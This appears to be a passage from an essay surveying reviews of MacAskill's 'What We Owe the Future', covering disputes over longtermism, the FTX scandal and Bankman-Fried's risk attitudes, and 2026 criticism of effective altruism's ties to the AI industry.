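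MacAskill stops following this reasoning at an earlier point. His book says it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome, in passages that he later circulated and that Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* discusses. This rules out killing people to reduce the risk of extinction, but not Beckstead's conclusion, since choosing to save one person rather than another does not normally harm anyone. To avoid that conclusion, MacAskill has to rely on longtermism being only one priority among several, and then he has to say how much the others count.

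### What the reviewers disputed

The favourable reviews mostly took up the book's moral appeal. A hostile critic lists the *Guardian*, Oliver Burkeman's newspaper, among the publications that gave the book positive coverage. The *Financial Times* ran Harford's (2022) review, *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill*, under a headline about "our obligation to the unborn billions" and a subheading about our neglect of their interests. Both take MacAskill's side, but editors usually write such lines, and Harford may have been less enthusiastic.

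Baggini's review is mixed and says almost nothing about money. He disputes the ethics of equal concern but likes the practical advice. He also asks for modesty about what we can know and plan, and thinks MacAskill would agree. UnHerd's essayist is mainly interested in the people behind longtermism, calling it "an unashamedly nerdy endeavour" and a superhero quest for "skinny, specky, brainy philosophers". The essayist worries about its appeal to technologists with millions to spare, and objects that the underlying ethics gives people no real excuse for putting their own lives and loved ones before strangers.

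The left-wing critics cared much more about the backers. Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, argued that longtermism makes billionaires' plans for space look moral and scholarly, and that effective altruism suits rich people who would rather donate than pay tax. The New Republic's reviewer saw "billionaire politics" behind the philosophy. Both quoted Musk's remark that the book is "a close match for my philosophy".

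Wealthy donors can influence which arguments people hear, though their approval doesn't make an argument wrong. The New Republic's reviewer gives some evidence of this influence, including a $7.5 million grant in 2021 for research on humanity's long-run future, from a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and prizes of $100,000 for new blogs on the movement's themes. The reviewer also reports that MacAskill said explicitly on effective altruist forums that, for marketing reasons, the movement should play down strong longtermism, the view that the far future is *the* key priority. If he did say this, his comments support the charge Torres made in *Salon* much better than the book's mild wording does.

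The hostile reviewers could be overconfident too. Marx wrote that MacAskill supports the Repugnant Conclusion and would accept mass death in the near term for the sake of trillions of future people. MacAskill's public position is only that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be acceptable, and his remarks about doing harm count against the claim about mass death. The New Republic's reviewer dismissed endless growth as impossible, citing an estimate that decarbonisation would need 940 million tons of nickel, or 400 years of mining at current capacity. But the 400-year figure is of little use unless mining capacity stays the same.

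### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have misappropriated customers' money. He was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Bankman-Fried was a student when MacAskill met him and persuaded him to try "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Mounk writes in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that the scandal did so much damage because many of the movement's intellectual leaders were close friends of Bankman-Fried and most of its core institutions had come to rely on him. MacAskill served on the board of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund until 2022.

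Suspicion of crypto money predated the scandal. *Inside effective altruism*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2022, described voters in Oregon who distrusted Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate with longtermist priorities, partly because of a possible crypto connection. Marx's essay appeared on 14 November, within days of the collapse, and attacked several billionaires without mentioning Bankman-Fried. If Marriott wrote during the August and September publicity, he could not have known about the fraud either, so it cannot explain any doubts he had then.

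Afterwards commentators wrote less about unborn people and more about Bankman-Fried. Táíwò and Stein warned in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that the movement could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". Malik (2023) discussed the ethics of earning to give in *Ineffective Altruism*, published in the *Observer* under a headline that called the practice "morally shaky". Hobson, in the *Spectator*, called the movement "an ideology of hubris" and wrote that the rationalists had forgotten one source of risk, "themselves". Critics also continued to complain about taste. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, picked out two attacks that followed Bankman-Fried's sentencing, one of them titled "Neo-Utilitarians Are Utter Philistines".

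A fraudster's belief in longtermism is no evidence against it. John Q, in *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), called arguing otherwise the worst form of ad hominem. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), Eric Schliesser set aside MacAskill's association with FTX before criticising the book, but reminded readers that the movement had benefited directly from fraud.

FTX is stronger evidence about the movement's judgement. MacAskill wrote that he had put his trust in Bankman-Fried, and spoke of his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". People who hope to foresee catastrophes had missed one in their own circle, though FTX's investors, who had good reason to look, missed it too. Commenting on a post titled *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, Neel Nanda objected that FTX was not an effective altruist organisation. The post's author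 saw a need for people with more institutional experience, who would often be much older.

It is harder to say whether the philosophy encouraged the fraud. MacAskill insisted that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. In an interview after the collapse, Bankman-Fried seemed to agree that his talk of ethics had been "mostly a front". Many people took this to mean that he had never believed in effective altruism. Eden Lin, commenting on Daily Nous, thought he was admitting only that he had never believed in limits on what one may do for the greater good, though another commenter disputed this. If Lin is right, that is worse for the movement, because Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere believer who ignored the limits MacAskill stressed.

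An interview Bankman-Fried gave in March 2022, months before the collapse, is more revealing about the theory. Cowen offered him a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing. He said yes, with a small caveat. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value should always play again. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Avram Hiller, who quoted the exchange on Daily Nous, also recalled Bankman-Fried giving FTX only about a 20% chance of success. If that is right, his mistake was probably being willing to accept odds he knew were poor, rather than overconfidence.

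Longtermists who want to protect humanity should refuse Cowen's gamble, so they cannot rely on expected value without limiting the risks they take. This objection would be just as strong if FTX had been honest and were still in business.

### The complaints that lasted

Effective altruism returned to the news in September 2026, when the US Department of Defense posted a picture of President Trump with the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed it as "defective altruism" earlier that year, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, had used the same pun as a headline in 2022.

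That month Kathleen Stock, whom readers had addressed as the author of UnHerd's 2022 essay, wrote about the movement for the same site in *The cult of AI armageddon* (Stock, 2026). She calls it an extremely well-funded ideology that turns ethics into "a kind of nerdy accounting system", and says its members trust their high IQs and moral reasoning to save the world. The complaints about arrogance, calculation and money had barely changed in four years, but Stock now also suspects bad faith and takes seriously the idea that the industry's warnings about misaligned AI are a "psyop". As evidence she lists links between AI companies and the movement, including investments in Anthropic by Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. These links are relevant to conflicts of interest, but they would exist whether or not the warnings were sincere.

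Stock doubts the alarm about AI, whereas Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants someone to act on it and thinks the same closeness to the AI industry leaves effective altruists too compromised to lead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's stock market flotation to bring the movement billions of dollars, so the sums involved may soon be much larger than they were in 2022.
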